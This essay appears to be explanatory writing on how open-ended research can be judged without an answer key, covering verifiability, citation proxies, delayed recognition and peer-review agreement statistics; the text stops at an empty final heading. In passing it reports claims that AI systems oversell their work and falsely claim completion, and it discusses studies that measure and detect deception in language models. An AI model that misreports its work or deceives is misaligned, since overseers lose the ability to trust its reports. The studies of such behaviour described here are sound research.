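# Judging open-ended research without an answer key

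## What would it mean for research to have an answer key?

Open-ended research is research in which nobody has fixed in advance what a successful result looks like. Examples include a historian's new reading of an archive and a computer scientist's experiment on how a language model behaves. Journals choosing what to publish and funders choosing what to pay for judge such work mostly by asking other researchers for their opinions. A mathematics exam, by contrast, has an *answer key*, a record of correct answers that is fixed independently of the judge and that anyone can use to mark the work.

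*Generation* means producing a piece of work, such as a proof, an experiment or a paper. *Evaluation* means judging how good a finished or proposed piece of work is. *Verification* is evaluation by a procedure that reliably settles whether the work meets a stated criterion. Marking against an answer key is verification, but plenty of verification needs no key. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules without seeing the solution. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* makes the same distinction between a coding task that comes with its own tests and a competition maths problem, which a checker can mark using a stored answer. An open conjecture has no stored answer either, but a competent reader can check a proposed proof line by line.

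### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the work of solving a task with the work of checking the answer. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A diet such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are also harder to check than to propose, so the familiar claim that judging work is easier than producing it cannot hold for every task.

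Wei lists five properties that decide how easily developers can train an AI system to do a task:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** a checker needs no more than a few seconds for any given solution.
- **Scalability:** a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
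- **Continuous reward:** a checker can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one has all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by a refined form of guess-and-check, has tackled problems of this kind. A program can tell almost at once whether a candidate packing is legal and how large the outer hexagon is, and smaller is better. The diet example fits much less well. People would probably agree that better health is the goal, but the test is slow and noisy, since dieters cheat and fall ill for unrelated reasons. Many research papers fit even less well, because their readers do not agree on what a good result would be.

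Wei points out that people can make every later check easier by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. But somebody has to choose the tests, and Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same ones for the same software. A program can pass its tests even if they check for the wrong thing. The same problem affects any *proxy*, meaning something measurable that people use in place of the quality they care about. Citations are a proxy for a paper's importance, but a checker can count them correctly and still know little about whether the paper was important. A score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) is likewise a proxy for what a system can do.

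### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. They take the idea from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

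A fuzzy task can be easy. People are good at recognising a bus in a picture, though it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. Leike gave further examples in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: judging which of two replies from an AI assistant is better, or whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Leike said that such questions have true answers, but that researchers usually cannot get at them and build proxies instead. At the time, researchers could mostly pay people to answer these questions, but Leike did not expect that to last.

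It stops working on what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise tasks*. These are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and not merely noisy. A little arithmetic shows why the difference is important. Suppose *n* judges each score a paper, and each score is the paper's true quality plus an error *b* that all the judges share, plus an independent personal error with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is then

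*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. For the bus, *b* is close to zero, so a handful of people is enough. When *b* is large, a hundred judges will agree closely on an average that is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that deciding what a whole body of experiments implies is a hard-to-supervise task of this sort. One example is judging whether an advanced AI system is safe when every available experiment measures a proxy for safety and many of the experiments share assumptions. They cite the history of science as evidence that expert judgement can fail in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. Polling more physicists in 1880 would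 only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The example is awkward, though, because physicists could recognise the shared error only after better evidence had arrived, and nobody can estimate *b* from a set of reviews alone.

Real research tasks tend to mix these kinds. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, is less clear-cut than it first appears. Bowkis and colleagues note that it involves many judgement calls about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a given transcript and how to present the findings.

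### The questions inside "is this research good?"

Institutions that judge research usually ask reviewers to consider several criteria. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, has its reviewers consider quality (which includes whether the evidence supports the claims), clarity, significance and originality. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asks for separate ratings of soundness, significance and novelty. Britain's national research assessment uses originality, significance and rigour. Its definitions, given in Edinburgh Napier University's *Output Assessment Criteria* (2019), include in significance the influence that the work "is likely to exert", so an assessor who rates significance is partly making a forecast.

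A paper can rate high on one criterion and low on another. eLife, a life sciences journal, stopped issuing accept-or-reject decisions after peer review and now publishes assessments on two scales, one for the significance of the findings and one for the strength of the evidence. In one hypothetical assessment it offers as a model, a paper reports a new way for mammalian cells to move. The discovery is rated "fundamental", the second-highest grade for significance, but the functional analyses behind it are rated "inadequate", the lowest grade for evidence. An example from NeurIPS fails on originality instead. Anyone can rigorously show that a linear classifier (a rule that sorts data with a straight boundary) cannot reproduce a curved boundary. The result is important, but it would surprise no one in the field.

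At least five questions are folded together here:

- Is it correct? Did the experiments come out as the authors report, or do the steps of the proof follow?
- Is it new?
- Does it support its conclusion, or do the authors claim more than their results allow?
- Does it matter?
- Was it the best use of the effort?

Research is correct if its results are right and its conclusion follows from them. Its value depends on whether it is new, important and a good use of effort, and correct research can fall short on any of these. For example, an accurate count of the commas in last year's conference proceedings would probably be new, but it would not be important or worth the effort.

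Reviewers see the finished paper and not the projects its authors passed over to write it, so the review criteria above understandably leave out whether the effort was well spent. But funders and heads of laboratories must consider this. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research, or choosing which directions deserve resources, among the important tasks that are hard to supervise.

### An invented paper on deception

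A made-up paper, similar to real ones, can show how the five questions differ. In it, researchers use a new method to train a small language model. They test the model in 500 conversations in which it plays someone selling a used car, and a second AI model marks each conversation as deceptive or honest. Before the training, 40% of the conversations were marked deceptive, and afterwards 10% were. The researchers conclude that their method reduces deception in language models.

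| Question | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Rerunning the training and the test with the authors' code | Today |
| Is it new? | Searching earlier work for the same method | Today, for the most part |
| Does it support its conclusion? | Trying other situations and models, and finding an agreed way to tell deception from things that resemble it | Partly today, partly later |
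| Does it matter? | Seeing whether later researchers and developers come to rely on it | Later, perhaps after many years |
| Was it the best use of the effort? | Comparing it with what the same people would otherwise have found | Perhaps never |

"Today" means that somebody could check now, even if nobody does. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line, even in papers whose main contribution is a proof.

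A paper's conclusion is harder to judge than its measurements. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They then asked the models which of two rooms they would recommend to a burglar, and counted it as deception when a model pointed to the room with the cheap object. In a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17%. In another scenario, a treasure hunt against a rival, the same model's rate barely changed, going from 100% to 99.68%, while two larger models dropped to zero. A reader can accept all these figures and still be unsure whether "the method reduces deception in small models" is a fair summary. Testing more scenarios would help, and anyone could do that now.

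Deception itself has no answer key. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of scoring it, all of which use an AI model as the judge. One score is the share of a speaker's statements that are false. Another, called deceptive regret, is how far the listener's beliefs move during the conversation. An honest seller who tells an ignorant buyer everything about a house would do well on the first and badly on the second. Abdulhai and colleagues prefer their own measure, belief misalignment, which is the distance between what the listener ends up believing and the truth, because it agrees best with human judgements of deception. That is sensible, but it uses human opinion in place of an answer key. They also report that their training cut deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to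 follow instructions, but the meaning of that figure depends on how well the measure captures deception.

Human opinion may not be enough for the cases that worry safety researchers most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as honesty or as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably carrying out a conditioned response. Role-play, as in the car seller example, is even harder to classify. The drop from 40% to 10% could mean that the model has become less inclined to deceive, or merely that it has become worse at playing a shady salesman. Researchers could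 narrow this down today by testing closely matched variations of the conversation, but settling it may have to wait until they understand much better what it means for a language model to believe or intend something.

### Why AI researchers care

Developers can train an AI system on a task, or trust it with one, only as far as someone can tell good work from bad. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has similarly observed that gains have been larger in code and maths than in writing or consulting, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. On trust, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI systems often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly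 on larger and harder tasks. This matters for plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), calls "a hard fuzzy task".

Work like the deception paper has no answer key for three reasons. The consequences that would show whether the paper mattered come late and are spread across other people's work. Experts who read it today may disagree about how good it is. And the decision to study car sellers, out of many possible experiments, depended on *research taste*, the ability or preference a researcher uses to choose problems, ideas and experiments without proof that they are the right ones.

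## Can the consequences of research settle how good it was?

One natural reply is that research does have an answer key, and judges only have to wait for it. If the training method in the invented deception paper is any good, the argument goes, other laboratories will adopt it, and in ten or twenty years anyone will be able to see that the paper mattered.

The consequences of research can sometimes settle how good it was. In the 1960s, Peter Higgs and François Englert predicted a particle that experimenters at the CERN laboratory found in 2012, and the two won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2013. Few physicists would now dispute that the prediction was worth making. But the confirmation took about half a century, and most research never gets such a clear test.

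### How late recognition can come

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly a great deal. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched for them partly because scientists under evaluation sometimes claimed that their neglected papers were ahead of their time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, because other scientists took 34 years to catch up with his 1865 work on plant genetics.

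Van Raan counted a paper as deeply asleep if it averaged at most one citation a year over a period of five to ten years. He then counted its citations over the next four years. Of about a million papers from 1988, 41 slept deeply for ten years and then collected between 21 and 30 citations, and another seven collected more. Across all his sleeping periods, the number of sleeping beauties *N* roughly followed

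*N* ∝ *s*^(−2.7) × *a*^(2.5) × *w*^(−6.6),

where *s* is the number of years asleep, *a* the number of citations during the sleep and *w* the number in the four years after it. With the other quantities fixed, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of such papers by about 6.5, and doubling the citations on awakening divides it by nearly 100. So scientists who plead Mendel syndrome are occasionally right, but not often.

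Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that cut-offs like these are arbitrary. They gave every paper a "beauty coefficient" instead:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ).

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations the paper received in year *t*, and *ℓ*ₜ is the number it would have received that year if its yearly citations had risen in a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The sum runs over the years up to the peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily from zero to ten a year over a decade scores 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it receives ten, scores 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

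Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for more than 22 million papers and found a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". That is true in the sense that there is no dividing line, but a score of only about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so even the modest example above would qualify. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), papers with a fair number of citations usually receive most of their credit within three to five years.

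In extreme cases, a paper's citations rise sharply only after many decades. By Ke and colleagues' measure, this happened in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper behind principal component analysis, a method for summarising data with many variables, and in 1994 for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics is complete. These dates overstate how long the work went without effect, because statisticians were using principal component analysis decades before 2002, and John Bell built his famous 1964 theorem on the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argument.

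All these studies can find only the papers that eventually gained recognition. Nine years after publication, a future sleeping beauty may look just like a paper that will always be neglected. An evaluator who dismisses every neglected paper will nearly always be right, but can't tell which few verdicts were mistakes. Even specialists in delayed recognition can miss such a paper. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation counting, wrote about delayed recognition in 1980, and Gorelik (2026) reports in *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* that the paper had only about ten citations by 2004.

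### The lengthening wait for a Nobel Prize

Prizes give a second measure of delay, based on a committee's considered judgement. In *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014), Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues compared the year of each science prize with the year of the discovery it recognised.

| | Awarded within 10 years of discovery: before 1940 | Within 10 years: after 1985 | After more than 20 years: before 1940 | After more than 20 years: after 1985 |
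|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy found a similar change using different data. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to papers less than twenty years old.

These figures don't establish how long it takes to find out whether research is good, because the delay could come from a queue, with more great discoveries than prizes to honour them. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell, told Scientific American that this was possible, and that people might also recognise the importance of some work only decades later. Becattini and colleagues doubt that a queue explains the delay, since committees with a growing stock of great discoveries would presumably not leave the very best ones waiting. They think breakthroughs in fundamental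 science are becoming rarer.

Some of the wait for a Nobel Prize seems to reflect real uncertainty. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) separates discoveries that scientists observed before they understood them from discoveries that they predicted first. Nobel committees took more than twice as long to honour the unexpected observations, whereas a backlog of candidates alone should delay both kinds about equally.

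In other cases the prize came long after doubts about the work had gone. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* recounts that Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for modelling the atmosphere in the 1960s, work that had become a foundation of modern climate models. The data also leave out scientists who died before they could win, because the committees do not consider dead candidates. So Nobel delays are a rough guide at best, and they cover only research that turned out extremely well.

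### What would have happened anyway?

Waiting longer would not help if a paper's consequences can't be separated from everything else that happened. The most extreme sleeping beauty in van Raan's study, for example, is a 1986 paper by L. J. Romans on supergravity, a theory in fundamental physics. Nobody cited it for ten years, and then it collected 64 citations in four. In the meantime, the string theorist Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon it described. A colleague remembered the older paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute, and Polchinski cited it.

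The citations are good evidence that the phenomenon mattered to physicists, but poor evidence that Romans's paper made much difference, because Polchinski apparently found it without the paper. Suppose a result brings a benefit *v* every year, and somebody else would have found it *d* years later. Then the first paper added about *v* × *d*, however long people go on using the result. A historian might make a decent guess at *v*, but nobody observes *d*.

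Consequences also don't determine how to divide credit among the findings that led to them. If a drug could not have existed without each of two findings, then each made a difference equal to the drug's whole benefit, and together they seem to have contributed twice what the drug is worth. If either finding would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so by the same reasoning neither contributed anything. Real discoveries draw on hundreds of earlier works, some indispensable and some replaceable by others. Evaluators can choose a rule for splitting the credit, but waiting longer won't settle which rule to use.

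A paper may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its argument. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of how a small group split up went almost unnoticed for about thirty years. Ke and colleagues describe how it became popular when network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for methods of finding communities in a network. The data proved very useful, but that is little evidence that Zachary's explanation of the split was right.

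Negative results have the opposite problem, because they can be useful without being cited. Suppose the deception paper had reported that the training made no difference. Another laboratory, about to try the same thing, might read it, drop the plan and work on something else for a year. That laboratory would write no paper about the project it never ran, so it would not cite the result, and nobody would think to trace the year's other work back to it.

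Citations also miss much positive influence. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, note that a conference talk can inspire research without being cited. They also describe interviews in which researchers who wrote landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, traced their ideas to practical problems and conversations with colleagues. The references in those papers served more to place the idea in its field than to record where it came from.

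Even a perfect record of influence would not settle whose use of the research should count. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculates the beauty coefficient, a measure of delayed recognition, for about 850,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two was only 0.09, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers identically. Papers that scientists were slow to notice were hardly more likely than others to be noticed late by inventors.

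### Citations as a stand-in for consequences

Citations are still the most common proxy for consequences, since they are easy to count and cover nearly every field. One problem is that papers with more citations tend to attract still more. In the *cumulative advantage* model of the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. If two papers are equally good, but one has ten citations because its author is famous and the other has two, the first is five times as likely to get the next one.

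Cumulative advantage can't fully explain citations, because it gives early leaders a lasting edge and so doesn't account for papers that become highly cited only after years of neglect. When Ke and colleagues simulated it on real physics data, the results did not come close to the observed range of beauty coefficients. Prizes do add to cumulative advantage, though. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) notes that a Nobel Prize raises a scientist's status, which brings more credit from peers and hence more citations. A winner's later citations are therefore partly a result of the prize, which makes them weaker evidence that it was deserved.

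Citation counts may be most misleading about unusual work. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. They scored each article's novelty by the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant parts of the literature. Only 11% of articles had any new pairs. Articles that scored in the top 1% of their field counted as highly novel.

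Over the full 14 years, the odds that a highly novel article would be among the top 1% most cited were 40% higher than for a comparable article with no new pairings. In the first three years it was less likely to be in that group, but its advantage appeared in the fourth year and kept growing. Moderately novel articles showed no clear advantage for at least nine years. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with an impact factor (average citations per recent article) 18% lower. Evaluators typically count citations over two or three years, so they would have underrated the articles that were more likely to become highly cited.

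If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, 40% higher odds give a highly novel article a chance of about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel articles still don't become big hits. A funder who backed every unusual idea because of this study would mostly be disappointed, but might well do better in the long run than one who backed none.

It is also unclear whether the score from Wang and colleagues measures novelty. Bornmann and colleagues compared it with the opinions of biomedical experts, who had tagged papers from 2013 to 2015 with labels such as "new finding". The score mostly failed to match the tags. A rival score, based on how rare a paper's journal pairings are, did better: an increase of one standard deviation went with about 7.5% more "new finding" tags. By their account, the Wang score counts a new pairing only if later papers repeat it within three years. That would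 exclude novel combinations that were not taken up, and so make the rest look more successful. It is less clear how this could explain the slow start, since requiring early reuse should favour papers that catch on quickly.

I would therefore trust the narrower result that papers joining distant literatures tend to be cited late. Ke and colleagues' data also suggest this, since about 80% of the thousand most extreme sleeping beauties drew at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. Bornmann and colleagues had to use expert opinion as the standard for judging novelty because nothing better was available. Researchers have also checked reviewers' scores against citations, so neither measure can serve as an independent answer key for the other.

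### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing deadline

Philosophers of science faced the problem of delay on a larger scale. Imre Lakatos wanted to judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos*, the members of a programme share a "hard core" of assumptions that they refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust less central hypotheses. A programme is *progressive* if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is *degenerating* if they lead to no new predictions, or if the new predictions fail.

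Einstein's general relativity shows the idea at its best. Einstein designed it to solve other problems, but it also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Lakatos originally gave a theory credit only for facts that nobody knew beforehand, and astronomers had known about the oddity for decades. He later accepted Elie Zahar's proposed change to the rule, which let Mercury count. The change was sensible, but philosophers had revised the standard to fit a verdict they already held, which an examiner with a fixed answer key cannot do.

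Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so its critics can judge it only with hindsight. Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But he argued that any limit is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had himself made much the same objection to critics who would reject a theory at its first failure.

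Lakatos answered by separating appraisal from advice. A philosopher can judge how a research programme is doing now without telling anyone to leave it, and its members may carry on as long as they admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. That complaint seems fair coming from anyone who has to decide what to fund.

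Later results can overturn a verdict on a research programme. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. On the encyclopedia's account, this put the environmental programme in the lead. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped supporting it.

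I think Feyerabend's argument works against any rule that treats a research programme's poor record as final, but it doesn't show that the record is worthless as evidence. A funder with money for only one of two programmes has to choose by a date set by the budget, not by a theory of scientific merit. The funder can treat a run of failed predictions as lowering a programme's odds of success and still set aside a little money in case it recovers.

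This defence needs evidence that past progress predicts future progress, which would be hard to get. Lakatos concedes in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that a brilliant school of scholars backed by a rich society "might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead". If so, a programme's later success partly reflects the talent and money it attracted, and funders who abandon degenerating programmes help cause the failure they predicted.

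### What delay does to a judge's skill

People can become very good at judgements they could not justify in words, and experienced researchers might develop this kind of feel for promising work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic about expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, spent several years comparing their views. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that to their surprise they mostly agreed. They conclude that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough chance to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

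Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Experts making long-term political forecasts do not meet them, and in Philip Tetlock's research they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

Judging the importance of research looks more like the political case. Suppose a researcher picks one main project a year and learns after 20 years whether each choice was good. Over a 30-year career, the researcher would get only ten verdicts, the first of them two thirds of the way through. With a five-year delay, there would be 25. The problems of shared credit described above would make even those verdicts less clear, and the field would have changed by the time they arrived. For some questions, such as whether a powerful AI system is safe, the clearest feedback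 might be a disaster, so the research has to be judged without waiting for it.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professions where researchers have found expertise. But they also say that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that a person can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. A physicist finds out fairly quickly whether a calculation contains a mistake or an instrument works, but skill at those tasks need not extend to guessing which line of research will matter in twenty years. Confidence spreads to other tasks more easily than skill does, and Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

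Feedback can be worse than none when a judgment helps cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so spread the disease to those patients. A senior scientist who backs a project with money, students and a good reputation has a milder form of the same problem. The project does well partly because of the backing, while rejected projects often disappear before anyone can find out whether the scientist was wrong about them.

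Statistical formulas often outperform people where the cues are weak, mainly because they apply the same rule every time. But Kahneman and Klein note that building one requires a reliable and measurable criterion of success, which open-ended research lacks. The quickest signal a researcher gets about a project's importance is whether reviewers and colleagues like it. Practice with that signal can teach a researcher to predict other researchers' opinions, but the value of this skill depends on how good those opinions are.

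## How far do experts agree on which research is good?

If expert opinion is a good guide to the quality of research, two equally qualified groups who read the same paper should usually reach the same verdict. They could agree and both be wrong, but if they disagree, either someone has misjudged the paper or the groups want different things from research. Several institutions have measured how often such groups disagree.

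### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 of these papers and both rejected 101, while the committees disagreed about the other 43.

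The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The chairs gave each chosen paper two area chairs (who weigh up the reviews and recommend a decision) and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split everyone at random into two committees. Neither committee knew the other existed. The committees disagreed about 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the reviewing had not become noticeably less consistent.

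Most of the public discussion was about the accepted papers. In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. In 2021 the figure was 50.6%, and when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

### How much of the agreement is luck?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, interpreted the 2021 results more favorably in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews perhaps 12 hours in total. Yet committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on the papers rated highly enough for a talk. Leike called this "an incredibly high agreement rate" and offered it as evidence that research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

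But some of that agreement would happen by luck. Suppose each committee accepted a quarter of the papers by drawing lots. They would both accept a paper 6.25% of the time (¼ × ¼) and both reject it 56.25% of the time (¾ × ¾), so they would agree on 62.5% of papers without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected from luck. A kappa of 0 means no better than drawing lots, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 77% observed and 62.5% expected, kappa is 0.39. The committees actually accepted 22.7% of the papers, which raises the expected agreement to 64.9% and lowers kappa to 0.34.

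| | 2014, accept or reject | 2021, accept or reject | 2021, chosen for a talk or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | 882 |
| Share chosen, on average | 26.2% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Observed agreement | 74.1% | 77.0% | 94.6% |
| Agreement expected from luck | 61.3% | 64.9% | 94.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Chosen papers that the other committee did not choose | 49% | 51% | 89% |

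Even a kappa of 0.34 may slightly overstate agreement. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements although neither committee reached a decision. Without them, agreement falls to 73% and kappa to 0.31. These figures are probably too low, since authors tend to withdraw when the reviews are bad, and both committees would have rejected many of these papers.

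Leike's figure of 94% is much weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. One committee picked 29 papers for talks and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed mainly about the 831 papers that neither picked. (Beygelzimer and colleagues give the agreement as 94.2%, but their counts work out at 94.6%.) A talk recommendation from one committee was also a poor predictor of whether the other would accept the paper at all. The other committee rejected the paper in 26 of the 54 cases, nearly the same rate as for ordinary accepted papers.

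Leike also compared the reviewers favourably with the people OpenAI paid to judge its models' output, who agreed with each other 70–80% of the time. If those people were choosing the better of two replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.6. That would mean they agreed more than the NeurIPS committees did.

The NeurIPS decisions contain real signal, as Leike says, which is respectable for 12 hours of reading. But the committees' level of agreement is only about a third of the way from what random selection would produce to perfect agreement.

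### Reviewers one at a time

Individual reviewers agree less than NeurIPS committees, which each pool several reviews. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Kappa averaged 0.17 in the studies that reported it. Most of the others reported an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the manuscripts, and it averaged 0.34. A value of 1 would mean that a manuscript's reviewers always gave it the same score.

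The true figure may well be lower, because larger studies tended to find less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when their results were encouraging. When they gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. They found no clear difference between disciplines, and so no support for the common idea that natural scientists agree more than social scientists.

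Grant reviewers do about the same or slightly worse. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The paper quotes a similar figure, 0.26, for the Austrian Science Fund, from *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), which analysed 23,414 ratings.

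Reviewers with specialist knowledge of an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

The most pessimistic results come from mock panels that copied the procedures of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. In these panels, 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues conclude in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

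In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement before and after reviewers met in four panels to discuss the applications. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with the other panels. A funder who saw only one panel would have overestimated how much reviewers agreed overall.

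Scores converged more in panels that spent longer discussing what each score should mean, with a correlation of 0.94. Such discussion could plausibly make scores converge, but four panels are very few to base a correlation on.

A good objection to the near-zero figures is that the NIH applications in the mock panels were all strong. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee) shows that restricting a sample to proposals of similar quality will often produce an estimate of zero. Reviewers who easily tell good applications from bad ones may still be unable to rank the good ones.

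Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, gave the closest scores of the four funders, on average about half a point from the mean on a seven-point scale. But the reliability of a single review was the lowest there, at 0.18, because the different applications got similar scores too.

So for a full pile of submissions, about 0.2 to 0.35 is a better estimate of agreement than zero. This is of limited help to a funder who can pay for only the top tenth or fifth of applications, because the difficult choices are then all among strong ones.

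Experts also disagree about research done by AI systems. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written analyses of how to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The study tested whether giving the AI systems a package of research instructions improved their work. The average score was 0.39 points out of seven higher with the instructions, but the experts differed from each other by 0.67 points on average, and their intraclass correlation was −0.15. That correlation is very imprecise because there were so few analyses, but two experts were clearly not enough to detect an improvement of this size.

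### What more reviewers can and can't fix

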